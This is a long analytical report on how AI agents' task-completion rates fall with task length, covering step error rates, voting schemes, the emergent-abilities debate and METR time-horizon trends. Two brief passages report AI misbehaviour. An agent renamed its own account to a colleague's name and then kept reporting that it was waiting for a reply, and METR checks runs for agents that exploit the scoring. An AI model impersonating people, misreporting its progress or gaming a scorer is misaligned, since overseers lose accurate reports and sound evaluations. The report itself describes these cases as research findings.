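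The same arithmetic is a problem in a larger study, *Beyond pass@1*, in which Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. The average completion rate was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer ones. Khanal, Tao and Zhou conclude that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of the 30-minute to two-hour tasks, where they expected 33%. That expectation assumes that the longer tasks have only four times as many steps. But those tasks take a person at least six times as long, and with six times as many steps the formula predicts 19%, slightly below the actual result.

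Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposedly fast decline to a positive correlation between errors, but at a given step reliability, such a correlation makes flawless runs more common. They also found that the decline depends heavily on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software work fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 minutes or more may need only four to eight actions from an agent, so human time is sometimes a poor measure of how many chances the agent has to fail.

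They also found that the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. This doesn't look like an accumulation of errors. Either the first part of a long task is bigger, or the agent does worse from the start when the whole task is long.

Zhao tested the second possibility directly, using chains of small calculations in which each step used the previous result. A 24-step chain was exactly the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Performance worsened further after step 24. Under a constant hazard, each 48-step chain's completion rate would be the square of its rate for the first 24 steps, but the actual rate was on average about 50 percentage points lower.

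Zhao counts only the steps before the first mistake, so self-conditioning cannot be the cause. Most of the extra difficulty for Qwen3-8B seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, even though they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger gap, 31.5 points, on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value, its error rates returned to the level of a short chain. Neither model was using tools or working as an agent, so the size of the effect may be different for agents. But the experiment shows that step reliability can depend on the length of the whole task, which the formula leaves out.

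Agents can also fail in different ways as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in controlled stages and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models. Failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting a constraint given at the start, became dominant as the tasks grew. An agent's error rate on short tasks may therefore be of little use in predicting the errors that will stop it on long ones.

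### The value of repairing mistakes

If an agent with a step error rate e repairs a share r of its errors, the longest task that it can complete at a rate s becomes

n ≈ −ln(s) / (e × (1 − r))

An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs no errors can complete a 69-step task half the time. If it repairs 90% of its errors, that length rises to about 690 steps, and if it repairs 99%, to about 6,900. Raising the repair rate from 0% to 50% doubles the length, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%, so each percentage point adds more as the rate approaches 100%.

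Better error repair could be a real source of abrupt change. Suppose the step error rate halves every year and the share of errors left unrepaired also halves. The rate of fatal errors then falls by three-quarters a year, and going from 10% to 90% task completion takes about 2.2 years, rather than 4.4 with no change in repair. A test that measured only the step error rate would miss half of this progress.

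It is harder to say how often real agents repair their mistakes. Wang and colleagues' study of dependability describes an agent that worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

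In 95 failed runs by teams of agents, annotated using Claude, the fault typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs the agents had evidence against the error before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample can't be used to estimate r, because it leaves out the runs that succeeded after an agent noticed a mistake and repaired it. But the results suggest that r could be raised, since the agents often already had the information they needed.

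Going back to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### A million steps without an error

Another way to deal with errors is to catch each one before the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves), but their success rates collapsed with more.

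Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model that does not reason before answering. They gave every move to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. They threw away answers that were unusually long or wrongly formatted, because the model tended to produce these when it was already making mistakes. The system made every move correctly.

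The voting rule has a simple formula. If the model picks the right answer with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, then the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Here k is the required lead, and has nothing to do with the k of the Weibull curve. Each additional vote multiplies the odds of a wrong decision by (1 − p)/p. At an error rate of one in a thousand, one more vote makes errors about a thousand times rarer. The lead needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues give:

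| Step reliability (p) | Lead needed | Average number of answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | impossible | – |
| 55% | 84 | 840 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |

This sharp threshold is in the system itself and does not depend on what users decide. With one competing wrong answer, a model can finish the puzzle if it is right even slightly more than half the time and gets enough votes, but no number of votes is enough if it is right slightly less than half the time. Above the threshold, the number of votes needed falls steeply as the model improves. If the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, the right answer only has to be the most common one.

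Voting works here because the steps are small. Meyerson and colleagues find that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece of work, because two correct attempts at a long piece rarely match word for word. When Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on answers that each covered several steps, it only marginally lengthened the tasks that models could complete.

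Splitting the work also keeps step reliability constant, as the formula assumes. Each copy of the model sees a short prompt with no earlier mistakes, and the error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew. *LEAD* (2026), which tests models on the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle about jumping checkers, describes the same arrangement as a way to stop errors from building up in the model's context. The arrangement works only if the description of the current state is complete. When *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* shortened the history that agents could see, their success fell faster as tasks got longer, probably because they lost information they still needed.

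Errors must also be independent enough for voting to correct them. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, gpt-4.1-mini never made an error on the same move twice. In the full run, a few moves were harder for no clear reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had consistently preferred a wrong answer on even one move, more votes would have made that error more certain. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon, which suggests that consistent failures are common in more realistic work.

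Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the model a correct strategy in advance. Every step had a single right answer that a program could compare exactly, and a short conventional program would also solve the puzzle. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. The sales-tax bug is more like that, because the agent has to work out the steps as it goes. Voting on each step cannot help until somebody has decided what the step should be.

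## Does the sharpness lie in the AI system or in the way it is scored?

A completion rate gives no partial credit, so a bug fix with one fatal mistake counts the same as no fix. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how much of the apparent suddenness of AI progress comes from this kind of scoring. Most of the debate is about language models that answer test questions, but much of the arithmetic also applies to agents.

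### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. Performance stays at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it.

Arithmetic was a prominent case of a sharp rise in scores. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, released in 2020, scored close to zero on sums with two- and three-digit numbers until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which scored much higher. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about ten billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more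 did much better.

The size needed differed between models. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance on 14 tasks with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had scored near chance on the same tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason.

Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection to their claim. They wrote that requiring an exact match on a long answer "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six tasks, larger models assigned a higher probability to the correct answer even at sizes where accuracy was still near chance. But they thought exact-match scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions and because it does not explain why the intermediate steps of a calculation improve.

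### One wrong digit

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. Take the sum 4,817 + 6,352, which equals 11,169. A model that answers 11,159 has four of the five digits right. It gets 80% if the tester gives credit per digit, and zero if the tester demands an exact match. If digits behave like the steps of a task, the chance of an exact match is p^5, where p is the chance of getting one digit right:

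| Digits right | Average number of wrong digits | Exact match | Correct answers expected in 100 sums | In 10,000 sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.24% | 0.2 | 24 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% | 3 | 313 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 17 | 1,681 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 59 | 5,905 |

Each row has one fewer wrong digit than the row above, but exact match rises by 3 percentage points, then 14, then 42. The size of the test also matters. On 100 sums, the model in the first row has a 78% chance of scoring zero and looking as if it cannot add. On 10,000 sums, it would get about 24 right.

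Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the sharpness comes from the scoring by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

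Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed any sign of emergence. Two methods, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the abilities on a hand-compiled list of emergent abilities. That share would mean less if BIG-Bench used those two methods for most of its tests, but they note that it often scores the same test in several ways. They also warn that some jumps may be luck, since they count about a million combinations of test, scoring method and model family. Their own figures (220 tests, 40 scoring methods and ten families) multiply to only 88,000, though that still leaves many chances for a lucky jump.

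The researchers also produced "emergence" where nobody had reported it, in small networks that compress and rebuild photographs. Larger networks had steadily lower average error. But when the researchers counted how many photographs had an error below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly as they grew.

Multiple-choice questions also have a cutoff, because the model gets the mark as soon as the right option becomes its most probable one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that a score can change smoothly with model size while the share of results above a threshold changes sharply. The share changes sharply only if many questions reach the threshold at about the same model size. If some questions are much harder than others, they reach it at different sizes and the average rises gradually.

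Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says, more cautiously, that large models may still have emergent abilities and that some of those already reported appear to be mirages.

### What exact match leaves unexplained

The formula in the paper also shows a limit to the argument. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss on each token, a measure of how little probability it gives to the right one, falls as a power of the model's size. Then

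exact match = exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer, N is the number of parameters, and c and a are constants. The larger a is, the faster the loss falls as models grow. As with an agent's error rate, the loss per token has to fall 22-fold for exact match to rise from 10% to 90%, however long the answer is.

The steepness depends on *a*. The rise from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in size if *a* is 1, and about a 480-fold increase if *a* is 0.5. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured a value of 0.083 for ordinary text in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. At that value, size would have to increase more than ten quadrillion-fold. The two largest GPT-3 models in the experiment differ 26-fold in size, so *a* would have to be about 0.95 for the rise to happen between them.

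All-or-nothing scoring therefore hides early progress, but it cannot produce a steep climb by itself. The model also has to improve at arithmetic much faster than at predicting text in general, and that faster improvement comes from the model, not the scoring. This supports Wei and colleagues' complaint about intermediate steps. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

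### Changes that survive a finer score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on the same collection of text. They plotted test results against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, results improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and maths problems in English and Chinese), models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

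The flat stretch remained when Du and colleagues scored the two exams by the probability a model gave to the right answer. It seemed to disappear under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, just by becoming less confident. If it gives 70% to one of four options picked at random and 10% to each of the others, it averages 1.02. If it gives 25% to each option, it scores 0.75, which is about a quarter lower. Schaeffer and colleagues cite LaMDA's smooth Brier scores as evidence against emergence, but some of that smoothness may also come from falling confidence.

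Du and colleagues found that results stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2, then improved gradually. A forecaster still can't tell from the flat part of the curve when improvement will start. The 2.2 threshold is also of little use for other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

Stronger evidence of abrupt change comes from training the same model many times. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. For each model size, they used 200 random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The groups remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous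 measure of loss.

Suppose that successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the chance of success rises with size:

| Model size | Chance of a successful training run | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

A laboratory that trains one model of each size will probably see a jump in performance, and the size at which it occurs depends partly on luck. The average over many runs rises smoothly with size. In the addition experiment, most of the change was gradual in this way, but highly successful models appeared abruptly when the researchers went from two layers to three.

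The same study also used a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, some of the retrained models scored near zero and others 25% or more. Random guessing gives 25%, so the models near zero had mostly failed to answer in the required format. The models did differ, but the jump was in their ability to follow a format rather than in their knowledge.

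Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the models. They studied copies of small Pythia models saved during training, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. These copies were usually 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000 steps. The jump came at a different time for each seed, and earlier on average in larger models.

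At the same moment, some of the model's attention heads, the parts that pick out relevant earlier tokens, began to find the previous occurrence of the number and copy what came after it. When the researchers transplanted these attention patterns into the copy of the model saved just before the leap, that copy gained most of the new ability. This is hard to explain as an effect of scoring. But the tasks were tiny and the largest model had 410 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about whether a whole agent improves abruptly.

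*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports breaks in several continuous measures at the same point in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since an ability can appear abruptly in one training run even if the average over many runs or abilities is smooth.

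### How small jumps make a smooth average

Michaud and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in discrete units, which they call quanta. A model either has a given unit or lacks it. Some units are useful far more often than others, and models tend to learn the most useful ones first. If the k-th most useful unit is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then after a model has learned n units,

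remaining loss ∝ 1/n^α

where the remaining loss is the part that further learning could remove. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many units removes 60% of it. Each unit makes a sudden difference to the few predictions that need it and hardly any difference to the average.

One artificial example had 500 subtasks. In each, a network saw a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to decide whether three particular positions held an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The network learned each subtask quite suddenly, but at different times, and its average loss fell smoothly.

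The pattern is less clear in real language models such as Pythia, where the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size but the loss on most tokens improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several units. That may be right, but it lets the theory fit both abrupt and gradual curves, so single tokens are a poor test of it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) tested the theory's predictions for the average loss and found that it predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. Researchers still use the idea. For instance, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a rule from it for training on limited data.

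If the theory is even roughly right, a smooth chart of average performance is poor evidence that every ability improves smoothly. Suppose the agent can't fix the sales-tax bug because it lacks one skill, such as working out why only some orders are taxed twice. If a new version has that skill, the completion rate on such bugs could jump while the average over thousands of different tasks hardly moves.

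### An effect of the scoring can still matter

The developer with the tax bug needs the whole fix, so a steep rise in the completion rate is a real change in how useful the agent is to them, even if the jump disappears under another score. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on people's preferences. In some work, partial success is useful. A translator can correct the one bad sentence in a page, so a score per sentence may be closer to the agent's real value to them.

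A forecaster, by contrast, needs a score that shows partial progress. Suppose one model gets 10% of digits right, which is what guessing achieves, and another gets 30%. Both will probably score zero on a test of 100 five-digit answers, although the second has learned something. The score per digit shows the difference, and the forecaster can use it to estimate how far a model is from getting whole answers right. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous scores for forecasting, or a very large test if the forecaster has to use an all-or-nothing score.

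Partial credit can also mislead. An agent that always misdiagnoses the bug but gets the other 49 of the 50 steps in every tax fix right has a partial score of 98% and a completion rate of zero. Converting one score into the other relies on the same assumptions as the formula p^n. It seems best to report both scores and to check periodically that the partial score still predicts the completion rate.

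### Capability has no natural unit

A deeper objection is that calling progress smooth assumes a scale on which equal distances represent equal improvements, and nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the leading models have risen on it in nearly a straight line. METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. The logarithm of the time horizon tracks the index fairly closely, so the two measures show much the same progress on different scales.

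Neither scale is more correct than the other. Epoch's index is built on the assumption that a model's benchmark score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. An S-shaped curve, the same one that predicts chess results from Elo ratings, converts that gap into a score and determines which improvements count as equal. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

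Time horizons have a natural unit, the minute, but it is a unit of human working time. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. This increase is larger than all previous AI progress combined if capability is proportional to minutes, but it is about 1.3 steps if each doubling counts as an equal step.

The step error rate has the same problem, since steady halvings appear as shrinking gains when measured in percentage points. "Smooth capability, sharp usefulness" is therefore incomplete without a stated scale. Claims that capability is accelerating, or that one model is twice as capable as another, also depend on the scale chosen.

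Other claims hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. The higher-ranked of two models still ranks higher, and a flat part of a curve stays flat. Training runs that form two groups with nothing in between still do so, although the gap may look larger or smaller.

The order in which models master tasks also doesn't depend on the units of capability, once the definition of mastery is fixed. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models through training on 91 simple tasks and noted when each model first passed a fixed accuracy. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). The paper reports 45 pairs of models, although nine models make only 36. Models mostly mastered combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the parts. But the agreement between models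 disappeared when Liu and colleagues defined mastery as a fraction of each model's own best score, so the order does depend on how the threshold is set.

The calendar time a crossing takes is the most useful measure of sharpness that does not depend on the choice of capability scale. Suppose agents fix 10% of a set of tax bugs one spring and 90% of the same set two years later. The crossing took two years, whether one measures capability by error rates, time horizons or Epoch's index. The figure depends on the choice of bugs and on the 10% and 90% marks, but both are easy to state. AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity is also in years, but it is less robust because it depends on the curve fitted to past progress.

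## How fast have agents' task-completion rates risen?

Dating the rise in completion rates from 10% to 90% requires results from many agents on the same tasks over several years. METR, which has the best-known record of this kind, measured that the length of software tasks the best public model completes half the time rose from about four minutes of human work in March 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. Completion rates on the tasks that people actually hand to agents have also risen quickly, but from a much lower level.

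### How METR turns test runs into a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the 2026 version, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley.

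The agent then gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times independently. A program scores every run as a success or a failure, and METR's staff review suspicious runs to check whether the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. One way to write it is

completion rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^b equals a quarter.

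GPT-5 shows how this works. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, noted when the results came out. Those two numbers fix b at about 0.82, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's completion rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
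| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The times measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The times also assume a person who is new to the problem. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would need less time.

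### From four minutes to a working week

In January 2026 METR replaced part of its task set and retested 14 models for *Time Horizon 1.1*. The first five rows below come from that release, and the others come from later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
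| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | unreliable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – |

METR's new task set raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, so a model's figure means little without the version of the test. Opus 4.5 has had three estimates. METR researcher David Rein explained the first, 4 hours and 50 minutes, in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). A few weeks later, the new task set gave 5 hours and 20 minutes. After correcting a mistake in its calculations in March, METR gave a figure of 4 hours and 53 minutes.

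Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon is 1.3 doublings beyond that of a model released only two and a half months earlier. At the pace METR measured for models since 2023, about 4.3 months per doubling, that gain would have taken five and a half months, so the model arrived three months ahead of that pace. Even this small lead may not be real, because the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 begins at 5.3 hours, hardly above its predecessor's estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

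In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks she thought this was far too cautious. The outcome of a working week, or about 40 hours, was near the top of her range, although METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's first measurements on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the leading models and names GPT-6 Astra as one that can finish week-long tasks. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at that rate, so the new figure continues the earlier trend without an obvious break. However,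 most of the figures for how long the new tasks take humans are estimates.

Progress was slower in 2025 for users who need high reliability. GPT-5 raised the best 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25. By METR's first estimates, Opus 4.5 then more than doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon but added only about two minutes at 80%. Part of the gap between those two gains is probably noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's curve predicted results on unseen tasks better, on 11 of 12 measures, when every model had the same slope. If the slopes are the same, the 80% horizon grows in proportion to the 50% horizon, and Opus 4.5's true 80% horizon was closer to an hour.

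### From 10% to 90% in months

The time an agent needs to cross from 10% to 90% on tasks of a fixed length is the number of doublings required, multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings depends on how the hazard behaves:

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months, at 7 per doubling | Months, at 4.3 | Months, at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of task, using Zhao's median estimate | 2.3 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
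| Constant hazard | 4.5 | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 7.4 | 52 | 32 | 27 |
| METR's curve with GPT-5's slope | 7.8 | 54 | 33 | 28 |

At the November 2026 pace, the crossing takes about 16 months with a constant hazard and about 27 with the falling hazard that fits METR's data better. The last two rows agree closely because both curves describe METR's mixture of easy and hard tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report another sign of this mixture. When an agent tried the same task several times, all its runs ended the same way in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs with METR's fitted probabilities would have agreed in about 60%.

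All these figures assume that the doubling time stays constant throughout the crossing and that a better agent stretches the curve without changing its shape. They also assume that the work resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear test of success.

By a rough estimate, agents took about three years to go from completing 10% of hour-long software tasks to completing 90%. If an agent's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's does, it completes 10% of hour-long tasks when its 50% horizon is about four minutes, and 90% when that horizon is about 15 hours. GPT-4 was near the first mark in March 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview passed the second in April 2026. The last third of the horizon's doublings between those marks, which raised the completion rate from about 67% to 90%, took roughly eight months, from the second half of 2025 to April 2026.

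The developer with the sales-tax bug needs an agent to succeed 70% of the time on a job that takes an hour by hand. On the same curve, this requires a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 50 minutes, which the best models reached in the second half of 2025. But the developer knows the shop's code. If a newcomer would need three hours, METR would count the bug as a three-hour task, the required horizon would be eight and a half hours, and the date would move to early 2026. The example is simplified, because real bug reports are vaguer than METR's instructions, but it shows that a threefold error in judging a task's length shifts the date by only about half a year.

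### Has the climb itself become steeper?

Horizons have doubled faster in recent years than they did before, at least on software tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. The January 2026 release gives 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which makes the November figure of 3.6 months look like a slight improvement. The November pace is nearly double the original seven-month pace but, if anything, slower than January's 2.9 months. The estimates cover different models and tasks, so neither comparison is safe, but together they fit a step up in pace around 2023 or 2024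 better than continued acceleration.

The early data cover only three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR could not easily retest because they do not work with the tools that newer agents use.

The measured pace also depends on the tasks used. On the old set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. That is 4.7 doublings in the 29 months between their releases, or one every 188 days. On the new set, the same two models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, or one doubling every 148 days. METR says it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

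Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because if every task really takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves and the time between doublings stays the same.

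Errors in METR's task times change the measured pace only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. If METR is right about its four-minute tasks but its eight-hour tasks really take four hours, an agent that progresses from one to the other has made 5.9 doublings instead of 6.9, and the true doubling time is 17% longer. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would occur if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. These errors matter more since the November update, in which most task times are estimates.

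Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that doubling the human time always adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Outside that range it rises fairly steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

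This can cause sudden jumps that have nothing to do with multiplying errors. If tasks of three, ten and 30 minutes are about equally hard, they all become feasible at about the same time, and a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the true horizon must therefore have crossed that range faster than METR's chart shows. They also estimated each model's ability without using task length, and after rescaling, these estimates lined up almost perfectly with METR's published horizons. The chart is thus a better record of ability than of task length, and its steady climb remains valid despite the criticism. Nobody can tell from the shorter tasks whether difficulty levels off again or rises steeply for tasks beyond 30 hours.

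Evidence from other measures is mixed. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several metrics and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and labs can train on the result. It found no acceleration on a machine-learning test without outside tools, but that test has too little early data to rule acceleration out.

The strongest claim of recent acceleration concerns one company, Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR used Epoch's index, which moves roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a doubled pace should mean a halved doubling time. The public models in the November update do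 not show that. Anthropic's internal models may be ahead of those it has released, but outsiders cannot check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Completion rates on real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them, up from 23% in March 2026.

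On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of that range is 2 hours and 50 minutes. For METR's tasks of that length, the GPT-5 curve at the top of this section also gives a 46% success rate. OpenAI's agents in November 2026 were therefore about as successful at delegated research as GPT-5 had been on these METR tasks in August 2025, some 15 months earlier.

The rate of improvement is closer to METR's. Assuming GPT-5's slope, a rise from 23% to 46% takes 1.85 doublings of the horizon, or one doubling every 4.3 months if the two figures are eight months apart. Assuming a constant hazard, the same rise takes only 0.9 doublings, or almost nine months per doubling. Two percentages aren't enough to tell which assumption is right, but under either one, delegated work is on the steep part of its curve and is moving up it more slowly than METR's tasks did.

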